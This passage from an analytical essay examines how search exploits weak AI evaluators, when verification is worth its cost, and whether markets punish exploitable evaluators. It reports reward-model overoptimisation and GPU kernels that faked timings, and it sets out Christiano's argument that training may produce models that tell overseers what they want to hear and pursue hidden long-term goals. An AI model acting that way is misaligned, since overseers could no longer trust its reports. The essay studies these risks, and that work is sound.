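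More elaborate combinations also give mixed results. In their work on weak verifiers, Saad-Falcon and colleagues developed Weaver, a single score that combines many judges and reward models. In Iyengar's comparison, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy on the maths problems, compared with about 81% for judges' votes. On GPQA it gave about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge's verdict. Neither method is a safe default, but a developer can find out which works for a task by trying both on problems with known answers.

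### Hidden tests and smaller searches

Hidden tests are good at exposing false positives. Without them, Stroebl and colleagues' weaker models would have looked as good as GPT-4o after enough resampling. But hidden tests lose their value if the search can keep submitting programs until one passes. Suppose a hidden test suite wrongly accepts 1% of bad programs, each independently of the others. If the system can submit 100 bad programs and keep any that pass, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The hidden tests are then part of the evaluator, and checking the result properly would require another set that the search has not used.

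Developers can also search less. Gui and colleagues used half of the questions in each task to decide whether to limit the number of candidates and the other half to measure the benefit. Compared with always using 32 candidates, the limit gained less than one point on average across all 65 combinations of task and reward model, but 9.2 points on the six bad ones. A softer rule, which doesn't always take the top-ranked answer, did about as well. Limiting the search therefore helps where an evaluator's top choices are poor and makes little difference elsewhere.

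### Updating the evaluator during the search

A search that exploits an evaluator's mistakes also reveals them, so developers who can measure the true quality of some of the chosen candidates can retrain the evaluator on them. In one set of experiments in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a search made hundreds of small changes to a program to raise its score. A fixed evaluator ended up overrating the resulting programs by about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the experimenters regularly ran some of the programs and retrained the evaluator on the outcomes, it overrated them by at most 0.04, even when the search moved to unchecked kinds of program after each update. The programs still had true scores of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for those found by running every candidate, because the evaluator remained too simple to recognise good ones.

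The paper also tested the idea in reinforcement learning by training a small language model to write Python programs. The table shows the average scores at the end of training.

| Source of the training score | Training score | True score from running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Reward model updated with a language model's verdicts | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Reward model updated with test results | 0.53 | 0.40 |
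| Test results for every program | 0.46 | 0.46 |

With the fixed reward model, the true score peaked at 0.62 and then fell sharply, while the training score kept rising. Updating the reward model with real test results on 10% of the programs prevented most of this decline. Updating it with a language model's verdicts helped less, because those verdicts contained errors. These are single training runs with a deliberately simple reward model, so the exact numbers could easily change, but the difference between 0.06 and 0.40 is large.

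How developers update the evaluator also matters. Showing a language-model judge a list of its past mistakes made its scores less accurate. Rescaling a judge's scores to match the true outcomes on average made them more accurate, but it couldn't improve best-of-N because it kept the candidates in the same order.

When the evaluator changes during a search, old and new scores are no longer comparable. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a self-improving system (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026), therefore keeps its evaluators fixed between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, a new evaluator can replace the old one only if it is reliably more accurate on a separate set of examples with known answers. If it does, the system deletes every score the old evaluator gave. Re-scoring takes a lot of computation, so the checkpoints get further apart as the search goes on.

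On coding tasks, the system reached a higher pass rate than the best earlier method while using 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted an average of 39% of the system's scientific papers, compared with 22% for a system with a fixed evaluator and a similar budget. This is weaker evidence of quality, because AI reviewers can share blind spots and one of the reviewers came from the system itself. On mathematical proofs, the best version averaged 4.3 out of 7, slightly above the 4.1 of a hand-built system, but fewer of its proofs earned full marks.

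The examples with known answers keep the evaluator from drifting, but they also limit what it can learn to recognise. Iacob and colleagues found that AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human ones, a bias that remained despite the reviewers' accuracy on the known examples. Correcting it required a separate reward for catching AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted.

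## When search at run time is worth its cost

Even an evaluator that stays reliable under search may not be worth running, because the same money could buy a better generator. Suppose a developer can spend $0.768 per question, an answer costs $0.01, and a check costs $0.002 (illustrative prices). The developer could buy 64 answers and check them all, buy 76 answers and return the most common one, or buy a single answer from a model that costs 76 times as much. A generation–verification gap makes the first option possible, but not necessarily the best.

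### Checking against voting

Majority voting needs no evaluator, and it works when right answers agree and wrong ones differ from each other. Singhi and colleagues compared voting with checking the solutions. Checking matched voting's accuracy with a quarter as many solutions, but the checks took far more computation than the solutions did. When the checks were counted, checking needed eight times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy on MATH, a set of school competition problems.

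The table compares checking with the best result that voting achieved. AIME is a harder maths competition.

| Model and problems | Computation to match voting | Computation for the larger gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B (a reasoning model), AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |
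| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | nearly double |

So voting gave better results at most compute budgets. But it stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and with more computation available, adding checks worked better, especially on hard problems. Training the verifier to check solutions also cut the computation it needed, to as little as a sixteenth. For budgets where checking is worthwhile, Singhi and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in computation should go toward about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

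Voting levels off because extra votes only make it clearer which answer the generator gives most often. Iyengar reports that voting among Llama-3-8B's answers on MATH stayed near 43% accuracy, although with enough samples at least one answer was right on 98% of the problems. Only an evaluator can find the right answer when it is in the minority. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) shows how much an evaluator's benefit depends on the task. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, a verifier cut the selection error from 24.7% with voting to 3.1%. On Cobbe and colleagues' school math problems, it made almost no difference.

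*Odds Law* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which checking takes far fewer calls than voting. A solver is right 55% of the time, and a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Voting takes about 1,400 samples to reduce the error rate to one in a thousand. With checking, each independent acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four, so five acceptances are enough, and the whole process takes a few dozen calls. But real checks often repeat the same mistakes, as Iyengar's judges did.

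A more recent paper, *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026), found no clear winner between checking a solution's steps and voting among several solutions. The verifier breaks a solution into small steps, has language models judge each one, and returns an answer only if every step passes. On 100 hard science questions, the verifier answered 35% of the time and was right in 87.6% of those cases, compared with 56.3% for the solver's first answers. It wrote about as many tokens per question as eight ordinary solutions. Voting among eight solutions, and answering only when enough of them agreed, also covered 35% of the questions and was right on 82.9% of those. The 4.8-point difference has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the test was too small to show which method is more accurate. Voting among 30 solutions answered 41% of the questions and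 was right on 92.7% of those, but used 1.57 times as many tokens as the verifier, counting both input and output.

The verifier may have room to improve, because part of its budget produced no judgements. Of the 88 problems completed in a separate diagnostic run, 52 failed while the system was rewriting the solution into steps, before any judge evaluated them.

Proofs have no short final answer to vote on. A developer can instead have many judges vote on whether the whole proof is valid, or have one model propose specific errors and others confirm them, much as in Leike's example of bug reports. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) found that proposing and confirming errors caught at least as many wrong proofs as voting on verdicts at every token budget shown. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a test in which proposing and confirming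 errors caught 58% of the invalid proofs in one difficult set, compared with 36% for 16 votes, with each method allowed to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. Training the model that confirms errors gave the same catch rate with about a quarter of the computation.

### Checking against a stronger model

Studies of verification usually report how much a checker improves on the generator, but a buyer also needs to know whether the checker would do better answering the question itself. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, measured this with 12 open models in four domains. One model answered a question, and a second read that answer and either kept or corrected it. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's maths answers, accuracy rose by 33.2 points over Llama alone. But Qwen3-8B scored another 6.4 points higher when it answered without seeing Llama's work.

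Having one model review another's answer beat using the stronger of the two alone in only 9 of 96 arrangements, although it cost 2.6 to 2.8 times as much as one answer from the stronger model. Reviewers tended to follow the answer they were given. When a stronger reviewer could solve a problem that the generator got wrong, the final answer was right only 40% of the time.

Letting both models answer separately and then choosing between their answers worked better. A small classifier using features such as answer length and the models' confidence gained 1.2 points over the stronger model for 1.9 times the cost. A separate language-model judge gained 4.1 points for at most an additional $0.21 per 1,000 questions. Always choosing the better answer would have gained 7.6 points. The second model was therefore useful for supplying alternative answers, but not for editing the first model's. Nearly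 all of these tests had extended reasoning turned off, and none used the largest commercial models.

A stronger model also has an advantage that resampling a weak one can't easily match. Llama-3-8B averages a 27% success rate per try on Iyengar's set of 128 MATH problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. More samples help little on those 44, even with a perfect verifier.

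Always using the strongest model is also a poor rule. In Iyengar's tests on MATH, it scored about 12 points lower on average than the best use of the same budget, mainly because small budgets couldn't cover even one answer from the large model. With a budget that covered three checked answers, the small model solved 36% of the problems. The result also depends on how prices rise with model size. On a set of programming problems, the strongest model was the best choice when its tokens cost no more than a small model's, or moderately more. It was slightly worse when prices rose in line with computation.

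Every fixed rule Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in some setting, including a rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues' results for dividing a budget between solutions and checks. With coding agents, for example, checking a single attempt lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct work and there was no second attempt to use instead. A planner that first measured the models and the verifier on a sample of problems with known answers came within 0.8 points of the best allocation in every setting. The planner requires some setup, but it seems a better guide than any general ranking of the three options.

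Developers can also make search cheaper. In Iyengar's tests, stopping at the first accepted answer saved 5–25% of the budget with about the same success rate. For agents that take many steps, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) gives cost formulas for sampling alternatives only at critical steps. Suppose input makes up three-quarters of the cost of a run, and rereading stored input costs a tenth of the normal price. Trying four options at one step in five then adds about 20% to the cost, while three more complete runs add 300%. Neither figure includes the cost of the verifier. The saving is useful only if the developer can tell which steps are critical.

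### When distillation pays for itself

With distillation, a developer pays for searching and training once instead of searching again for every question. At the illustrative prices above, 64 samples with their checks cost

64 × ($0.01 + $0.002) = $0.768 per question

Suppose that for $50,000, including the searches that produce the training data, the developer can train a model that answers equally well for $0.01. Each question then costs $0.758 less, and the training pays for itself after

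$50,000 / $0.758 ≈ 66,000 questions

A service that handles 1,000 questions a day breaks even in 66 days. At 100 a day it takes nearly two years, and by then a better model may well be available for less. The break-even point also depends on the size of the search that the training replaces. If eight samples would have been enough, the saving falls to $0.086 per question and the break-even point rises to about 580,000 questions.

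It is a strong assumption that a distilled model will do as well as the search, because the model can learn the evaluator's mistakes and may do worse on unusual questions. A developer with a reliable check can take one answer from the trained model and run the full search only if that answer fails. If 5% of answers fail, the average cost is about five cents per question, and the training recovers its cost after about 70,000 questions. The developer therefore keeps most of the saving even if the trained model isn't quite as good as the search.

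A one-off problem has no later questions to spread the training cost over, so search is worthwhile if the solution is worth more than the search is likely to cost. If a draw and its check cost 1.2 cents, one draw in a million succeeds and the check is sound, the expected cost of a success is $12,000. That would be a good price for a chip layout that saves a manufacturer millions, but not for the answer to a homework problem. An open conjecture is a similar case, and there may be no solved examples close enough to train on. The agent teams that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026 ran searches of this kind.

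However, a valuable answer and an easy check aren't enough if the generator never succeeds. *Probing Structural Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models with Algebraic Trapdoors* (2026) describes problems whose answers a program can check in about a millisecond. On the hardest one, a GPT model worked for 152 minutes, used roughly $5 worth of tokens and gave a wrong answer. Neither it nor a Gemini model solved the problem at any budget tested. Someone deciding whether to continue such a search has to estimate the success rate, and a long run of failures should lower that estimate.

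### What companies sell

OpenAI sells extra computation at run time in two forms. The first is a pro mode, which *Using GPT-5.6* says does more work on a request before returning a single answer. OpenAI charges for the tokens at the model's standard rates. The guide doesn't explain how pro mode arrives at its answer, so customers can't tell whether an evaluator picks it from several candidates. The guide recommends the mode for difficult tasks where a small improvement matters, such as complex optimisation or high-value code review, and advises against it for routine or high-volume work. This is close to the division the distillation arithmetic suggests. The guide also tells customers to measure the gain on their own tasks.

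OpenAI kept pro mode in its GPT-6 models. The strongest of them at release, GPT-6 Astra, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, notes that Anthropic charges the same for its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. At that price, an answer with 20,000 output tokens costs about $1, and a mode that used ten times as many would cost about $10. One OpenAI price list also calls GPT-6 Astra "GPT-6 Pro" and prices it at five times as much per token as GPT-6 Sol. A customer who pays for "pro" may therefore be buying either more work by the same model or a stronger model.

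The second form is a team of agents. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes a lead agent that divides a task among subagents, which work in parallel and report back. ChatGPT's "ultra" setting works this way. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, at most three subagents run at once by default, but there is no fixed limit on the total. The lead agent combines their reports into the final answer. This is partly division of labour, since the subagents may be doing different jobs. The only evaluator OpenAI describes is the lead agent's own judgement.

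Kharisma (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra*, reports that ultra mode scored 91.9% on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 coding test, the top result on OpenAI's chart and ahead of the same model working alone. OpenAI measured this itself, and Forkast reports that the mode uses tokens at a much higher rate. The higher score doesn't show that a team is the best use of the larger budget, because several ordinary runs with a good check might have done as well.

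Google's Deep Think also works in parallel. Dataconomy described it in 2025 as generating and considering several ideas at the same time, but that description doesn't explain how it chooses one. It is much clearer how AlphaEvolve chooses, because the customer usually writes the evaluator.

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Cambridge and Google Cloud, gives a better idea of how much parallel attempts help with office work. Two commercial models each made ten attempts at every task in five benchmarks, which included financial reports, spreadsheets and code. Each model then chose among its own attempts without access to the grading criteria. The table gives average scores out of 100.

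| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Attempt that a judge scores highest | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Kwok and colleagues' LLM-as-a-Verifier | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best attempt, chosen with the real grades | 62.7 | 63.1 |

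Voting and simple best-of-N gained at most one point from ten attempts. An analysis of Claude's work on one benchmark suggests why. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, the most common value was right only 47% of the time, although at least one attempt was right 74% of the time. VeriHarness did better because it opened the source files, recomputed totals and looked for evidence against values that every attempt shared. A verifier with the same tools but no instructions on how to investigate disagreements and shared claims gained about half as much.

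Zhang and colleagues report that their 26,000 or so attempts cost over $100,000, or about $4 each. A gain of about six points from nine extra attempts therefore costs roughly $35 per task, plus the cost of choosing among all ten. This could be a good deal for a report that would take a consultant several days and a bad one for a routine spreadsheet. The study doesn't compare the ten attempts with one attempt by a stronger model. Run-time search has the fewest alternatives for customers who already use the strongest model on sale, since they can't switch to a stronger one.

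### Whether better models absorb the gap

These results may mean that models gain the benefits of search through training. Reasoning models already check much of their own work while answering, so a separate check adds less. Prices have also fallen quickly. OpenAI's builder's guide reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, at a cost of $33.27. Three months later, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.0% for $1.33. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries. A developer who had built an expensive search system around GPT-5.5 to avoid paying for a larger model would have had little time to recover the investment.

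*Gemini Takes the Lead* reports something similar for Google. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, at $0.96 per task, while its predecessor scored 31.1%. The new model's score was less than 10 percent below Deep Think's. On other benchmarks, it scored much higher than its predecessor while using about as many tokens, so the improvement seems to have come mostly from the model. None of these comparisons shows how much of the progress came from distilling search results rather than from better data, larger models or other changes in training.

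On the opposite reading, each stronger generator makes search worth buying for a new set of harder problems. In the cost formula (g + v) / (pt), a better model raises p, the chance that one draw is right. If p on some hard problem rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the expected cost of a success in the earlier example falls from $12,000 to $120. Search on that problem becomes affordable, even though the same model now solves last year's hard problems on the first try. *VeriHarness* offers some support, since the gain was about as large for Claude Opus 4.8 as for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and perfect selection would have gained at least 13 points with either. OpenAI's decision to keep selling pro mode is weaker evidence, because customers may buy it without measuring what it adds.

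The two readings are compatible if they apply to different tasks. On a fixed task that many people repeat, a better model eventually makes search unnecessary, while search becomes useful on problems that the new model can solve only occasionally. How well search works on those problems depends on the evaluator. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models make errors that are harder to catch, so a rise in p can come with a rise in false positives. Subtler mistakes don't make Lean more likely to accept an invalid proof, and a verifier that can run the code or open the source files gets evidence that the generator may have missed. A model that only rereads another model's answer has neither advantage, so when that is the only check available, using a stronger model is usually better than adding search.

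## Whether competition rewards or punishes exploitable evaluators

A buyer choosing between a search system and a stronger model needs to know how often each gives wrong answers. Most buyers know only about the failures they notice, and a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts may look right to them too. Competition could then favour systems whose evaluators are easy to exploit. It should work against those systems when failures are obvious and the buyer bears the consequences.

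### Christiano's argument about inaccessible facts

Christiano made the pessimistic case in a 2020 essay, *Inaccessible information*. He calls a fact accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that predicts checkable facts would also report it. What Alice will say is accessible because people can wait and hear it, but what she is thinking may not be, even if a model has to represent her thoughts to predict her words. Similarly, people can read a bank statement without knowing how much money they really have, and can find an argument convincing without knowing whether it is correct.

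Trainers who want a model to report inaccessible facts can reward only answers that fit what they can check and sound plausible about the rest. A model that reports what it believes about Alice would score well, but so would one that works out which answer its trainers would like best. Christiano suspected that training would find the second model more easily, because a model that already predicts people well only has to replace the question it was asked with the question of what its trainers would like to hear. An honest model needs extra machinery to put its internal representations into words. The second model resembles Turner's evaluation-child, although its trainers did not intend to build it.

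The AI researcher Alex Flint illustrated the problem by imagining people who have machine learning but have never heard of Newton's laws. They can train a model to predict where the planets will be, because they can compare its predictions with the sky. If they also want the model to explain why the planets move as they do, they can reward its explanations only for being short and plausible, so they may get a convincing explanation that is false.

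Christiano then asks whether people can keep up with AI systems that pursue other goals. For any strategy that gains an AI money or influence, there may be an equally effective one that also serves people in the long run, but it doesn't help if nobody can recognise it. People might be able to tell that a plan makes a lot of paperclips but not that a plan leads to human flourishing. Anyone who picks plans by their checkable results would then find only the paperclip plan.

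The danger exists only if people care about inaccessible facts, knowing those facts gives a competitive advantage, and some AI systems can use that knowledge for long-term goals of their own. To support the claim about advantage, Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by testing which option does better on an easily measured number. Its code would become unmaintainable, it would use up its customers' goodwill, and it would get into trouble with regulators.

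In this example, the company with the exploitable evaluator loses, which seems to support the optimists. But Christiano worries that the winner could be an AI that uses everything it knows, including things nobody can check, to pursue a goal such as the highest total reward over the next 50 years. It might arrive at that goal by extending one its trainers could check, such as reward over the next 50 minutes. Any accessible goal that benefits from influence could be enough for a bad outcome, whereas a good outcome requires one particular quantity to be accessible. So competition could punish crude evaluators without favouring systems that do what people want.

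Christiano calls the argument informal and sees a reasonable chance that a solution lies in one of its gaps. For instance, reporting the truth takes slightly less computation than working out the truth and then deciding what to say, though he didn't know how to use this. A reviewer of the essay was more pessimistic and thought that safety and performance probably trade off. The GPU kernels that produced false timings confirm that search favours whatever the evaluator measures, but not the claim about competition, because people found those exploits by checking.

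### Whether designed systems could compete

If selecting systems by score is the problem, engineers could try to design AI whose workings they understand. Flint and Christiano discussed this option in the comments on Flint's summary of the essay. They mostly used "search" to mean training, in which an algorithm adjusts a network until it scores well and nobody designs what happens inside.

Flint compared this to a chopstick factory where one department makes sticks of various shapes and another sends back only a score for each. He accepted that the method is powerful but read Christiano's essay as a strong general argument against it. He also objected to Christiano's description of the alternative as despair plus a hope of finding some other way to build powerful AI. He pointed out that engineers had designed aeroplanes, railways and microwaves largely from first principles, so search was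 the newer approach.

Christiano agreed that this record was encouraging, but replied that in AI, search was badly outperforming design and there was no history of competitive designs to extrapolate from. He was optimistic mainly because AI systems might become the designers, which would let design benefit from large amounts of computation, as search does. He planned to keep working on safe ways to use search and to fall back on design if that looked hopeless. By then he hoped to have much stronger evidence that search could not be made safe, since other researchers would need it before they gave search up. Flint thought this was a good plan because Christiano's work would produce either a safe way to use search or evidence that there isn't one.

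The two men therefore differed mainly over how far the record of other industries applies to AI. Flint gave one example from AI, the self-driving cars of 2020, which he described as mostly designed, with search used only for perception and parts of planning. Another commenter summed up the history of AI as very smart people trying to do without search and not getting far until they used it on a very large scale.

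Designing part of a system by hand may sometimes sacrifice little performance. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero gets the rules of the game from its programmers, while its MuZero program learns its own model of the game, and the commenter who raised the example said that MuZero was only somewhat better. But understanding a system's starting design may not be enough to make it safe. Someone working on a hand-written learning algorithm told Flint that the safety problems remained very hard, because a system that has read a book contains ideas that nobody put there.

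AlphaEvolve partly fulfils Christiano's hope for AI designers because it produces programs that engineers can read and test. But its generator is a trained network, as are all the strongest AI models of 2026, so design still hasn't matched training on the test that Christiano cared about.

### A small model of what buyers notice

On the optimistic view, ordinary commercial incentives punish exploitable evaluators. Customers leave a supplier whose product keeps failing. A developer whose search returns fake improvements has paid for computation and got nothing, while a competitor with a better evaluator can offer real ones. Google's use of AlphaEvolve to schedule work in its data centres is a good example. Google pays for the search and runs the computers, so a fake saving would show up in its own costs.

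Whether these incentives are strong enough depends on how many failures buyers trace to the evaluator. Suppose a cheap evaluator saves $40 per task compared with a thorough one, but adds a 2% chance of a failure that costs $5,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5,000 = $100 per task, which is $60 more than the evaluator saves. A buyer who traces every failure to the evaluator will reject it, but a buyer who traces only 30% of them will count a loss of $30, believe the evaluator saves $10 per task overall, and adopt it.

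Delay and outside harm work in the same way. Let v be the share of failures that the buyer traces, d the present value of a dollar lost when the failure appears, and b the share of the harm that the buyer pays for. The buyer adopts the cheap evaluator if

$40 > $100 × v × d × b

In other words, the buyer makes the wrong choice whenever v × d × b is below 0.4.

| Situation | Loss the buyer counts per task | Does the buyer adopt the cheap evaluator? |
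|---|---|---|
| Buyer traces all failures at once and pays for them | $100 | No |
| Buyer traces 50% | $50 | No |
| Buyer traces 30% | $30 | Yes |
| Failures appear after ten years, discounted at 10% a year | $39 | Yes |
| Other people bear 75% of the harm | $25 | Yes |
| Buyer traces 60% and pays for 60% of the harm | $36 | Yes |
| One task in 50,000 causes a $5 million loss, but the buyer has only $1 million to lose | $20 | Yes |

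The factors multiply, so two moderate problems can have the same effect as one severe problem. A buyer would reject the cheap evaluator if it traced 60% of failures and paid for all the harm, or if it traced every failure and paid for 60% of the harm. If both figures were 60%, their product would be only 36%, which may be too low for the buyer to reject it.

Discounting alone changes the buyer's decision only if failures take almost ten years to appear. Delay does more harm by keeping the buyer from learning about failures sooner. A buyer who handles 500 tasks a month, with failures that take a year to appear, will have saved $240,000 by the time the first failure appears. By then, about 120 failures are due to appear, at a total cost of $600,000.

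Rare disasters are even harder to learn from. A one-in-50,000 chance of losing $5 million has the same expected cost as the original example, $100 per task. But a firm with 10,000 tasks a year has only an 18% chance of such a loss in any given year, so in most years its accounts show only the $400,000 saving.

Competition also puts pressure on suppliers who know that their evaluators can be exploited. A careful supplier has to charge $40 more per task, and a buyer who sees only $30 of benefit won't pay it. Leike's example of nutritional supplements follows the same pattern.

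Buyers are more likely to pay for a hardened evaluator when hardening costs less. If a supplier can remove the extra failures for $20 per task, even the buyer who traces 30% of them will pay, because that buyer expects to save $30. At $35, that buyer won't pay, although the fix would prevent $100 of losses.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that buyers treat the failures they trace as the only ones. A sensible buyer would suspect that some go untraced and audit the evaluator. Suppose the buyer runs a thorough check, at $50 each, on 1,000 tasks that the cheap evaluator has approved. The audit should find about 20 failures, well above the eight at which the cheap evaluator would break even. It costs $50,000, and a buyer who then switches back to the thorough evaluator avoids a net loss of $60 per task. The audit therefore pays for itself after about 830 tasks, so it should be worthwhile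 for any large buyer.

However, an audit needs a thorough check that gives an answer soon. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how firms will buy AI services, argues that in knowledge-intensive work a customer may need an expert to tell whether the output is correct, even after using it. The paper adds that if checking is hard only because nobody has invested in tools for it, the problem should shrink as the tools improve. Audits should therefore correct many markets eventually, but not those where the truth comes out only after years, if ever.

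### Checking as the scarce input

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu build a larger theory around the cost of checking. They write the cost of verifying a task as

w × t / S

where t is the time until the true outcome reveals itself, S is the checker's experience, and w is the wage that this experience commands. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Catalini and colleagues count this waiting as a cost even when nobody is working, because someone remains responsible for an error that hasn't come to light. Experience shortens the check but also raises the wage. A specialist who judges the work in half the time but charges three times as much makes the check 50% more expensive.

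Because the cost of automating tasks falls faster than the cost of checking them, the theory predicts a growing set of tasks that AI can do at low cost but that people can't afford to check. Firms will deploy AI on these tasks anyway, because they keep the gains while much of the risk falls on others. In the small model, this is a low value of b. The paper also explains that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on early because people can judge their output in seconds.

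Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of checkers to shrink too, because people learn to judge work by doing it as juniors, and firms are automating junior work. They cite a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The study supports the claim about junior jobs, but the later shortage of expert reviewers is still a prediction.

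The theory is weakest where it treats checking as limited by human time. The proof checker Lean can check a proof without a human reader. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because both have the same blind spots. That warning fits a model reviewing its own answers, but it applies much less to a formal proof checker or a program that runs the code. Lu and colleagues found that models from different families catch more of each other's mistakes. Human time should matter most where neither a program nor an independent model can settle the question.

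The paper gives reasons for optimism. It advises companies to treat verification as a production technology, and increasingly as the one that rivals find hardest to copy. It also predicts that firms will earn money by insuring the results of AI work. An insurer could correct errors that individual buyers can't see. A firm with 10,000 tasks a year will rarely see a disaster that occurs once in 50,000 tasks, but an insurer that covers five million tasks a year would see about 100. It could then charge more for clients with weak evaluators. This works only if failures are traceable and fairly independent. If a single flaw affects all clients at once, the insurer may discover it too late to pay the claims.

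### Papers that outran their reviewers

In scientific publishing, generation has grown faster than checking. arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), relies on volunteers to screen submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026. Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets that month.

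On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small group of authors was sending in many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks. People who submitted weak papers had little reason to stop, because they gained publications while moderators did the extra work and other authors faced the delays.

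Rejected papers count towards the limit, as Avasthi (2026) points out, so people can't keep resubmitting until something gets through. Suppose a weak paper has a 10% chance of passing. Someone who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, compared with 19% for someone who submits two. The cap works like a limit on N in best-of-N, reducing the number of attempts without making the moderators better at judging them.

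The cap also has drawbacks. Avasthi argues that the amount of science entering the record now depends on moderators' time rather than on how much science people do. A third paper in a month has to wait whether it is good or bad. Authors can also get around the cap, since it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to everyone listed on it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

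Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap, so the rise doesn't prove that it failed. Some of the increase of 1,789 may have come from another attempt to control AI-written papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received 1,665 submissions and required authors to post each one on arXiv before the November 2 deadline.

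STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes a harder problem than spam, which is that AI tools now let people solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone wanted them solved. The two previous conferences had each attracted about 800 submissions, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time. The STOC list of 1,665 papers comes to about 17 for each of the 99 committee members, before allowing for the several reviews a paper usually gets. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, grew even faster, from 12,000 to 20,000 and then 60,000 in two years.

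STOC's new rules shift some of the checking to authors. Nobody may appear on more than five submissions, all papers are public and carry their authors' names, and an author has to explain each paper in a 20- to 30-minute video. Publishing the papers also lets reviewers use language models without breaking confidentiality. Reviewers don't have to watch every video, since that would take at least 555 hours. But STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

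The video resembles a witness for the claim that the authors understand their paper. It is also a new proxy. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, and a good speaker could learn a script without understanding the proof. A poor speaker with an excellent result could lose out. STOC will announce its decisions on February 1, 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well the rule works.

### When every theorem is correct

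Many mathematicians are troubled by a problem that better reviewers wouldn't solve, because it remains even if every proof is right. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of understanding, and argue that AI companies harm the field by using famous problems as benchmarks.

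The proxy used to work because people who solved a famous problem reliably came up with new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until they could teach them to students. An AI system can produce the solution without anyone going through that process. The medallists fear that there could be so many true statements that nobody is left to develop the ideas behind them. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions without properly crediting earlier work.

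This is over-optimisation against a sound verifier. Lean correctly verifies that the theorem is true, but it doesn't measure what is lost. Competition is unlikely to correct this, because a company gets publicity on the day it announces a proof, while any harm to the training of mathematicians would appear years later and fall on other people. The medallists argue that this harm is coming but don't measure it.

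The two replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) are quite different. In one, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the objections won't age well. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but notes that mathematicians already build on theorems they don't fully understand, and that some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. He sees formally verified AI proofs as another tool for mathematicians, and would consider it a discovery in itself if famous problems turned out to be easy for machines.

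Nguyen is right that people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. His reply is less convincing about where future understanding will come from, since somebody has to want to interpret the machine's proofs and have the training to do it. He also works for one of the companies that the declaration criticises.

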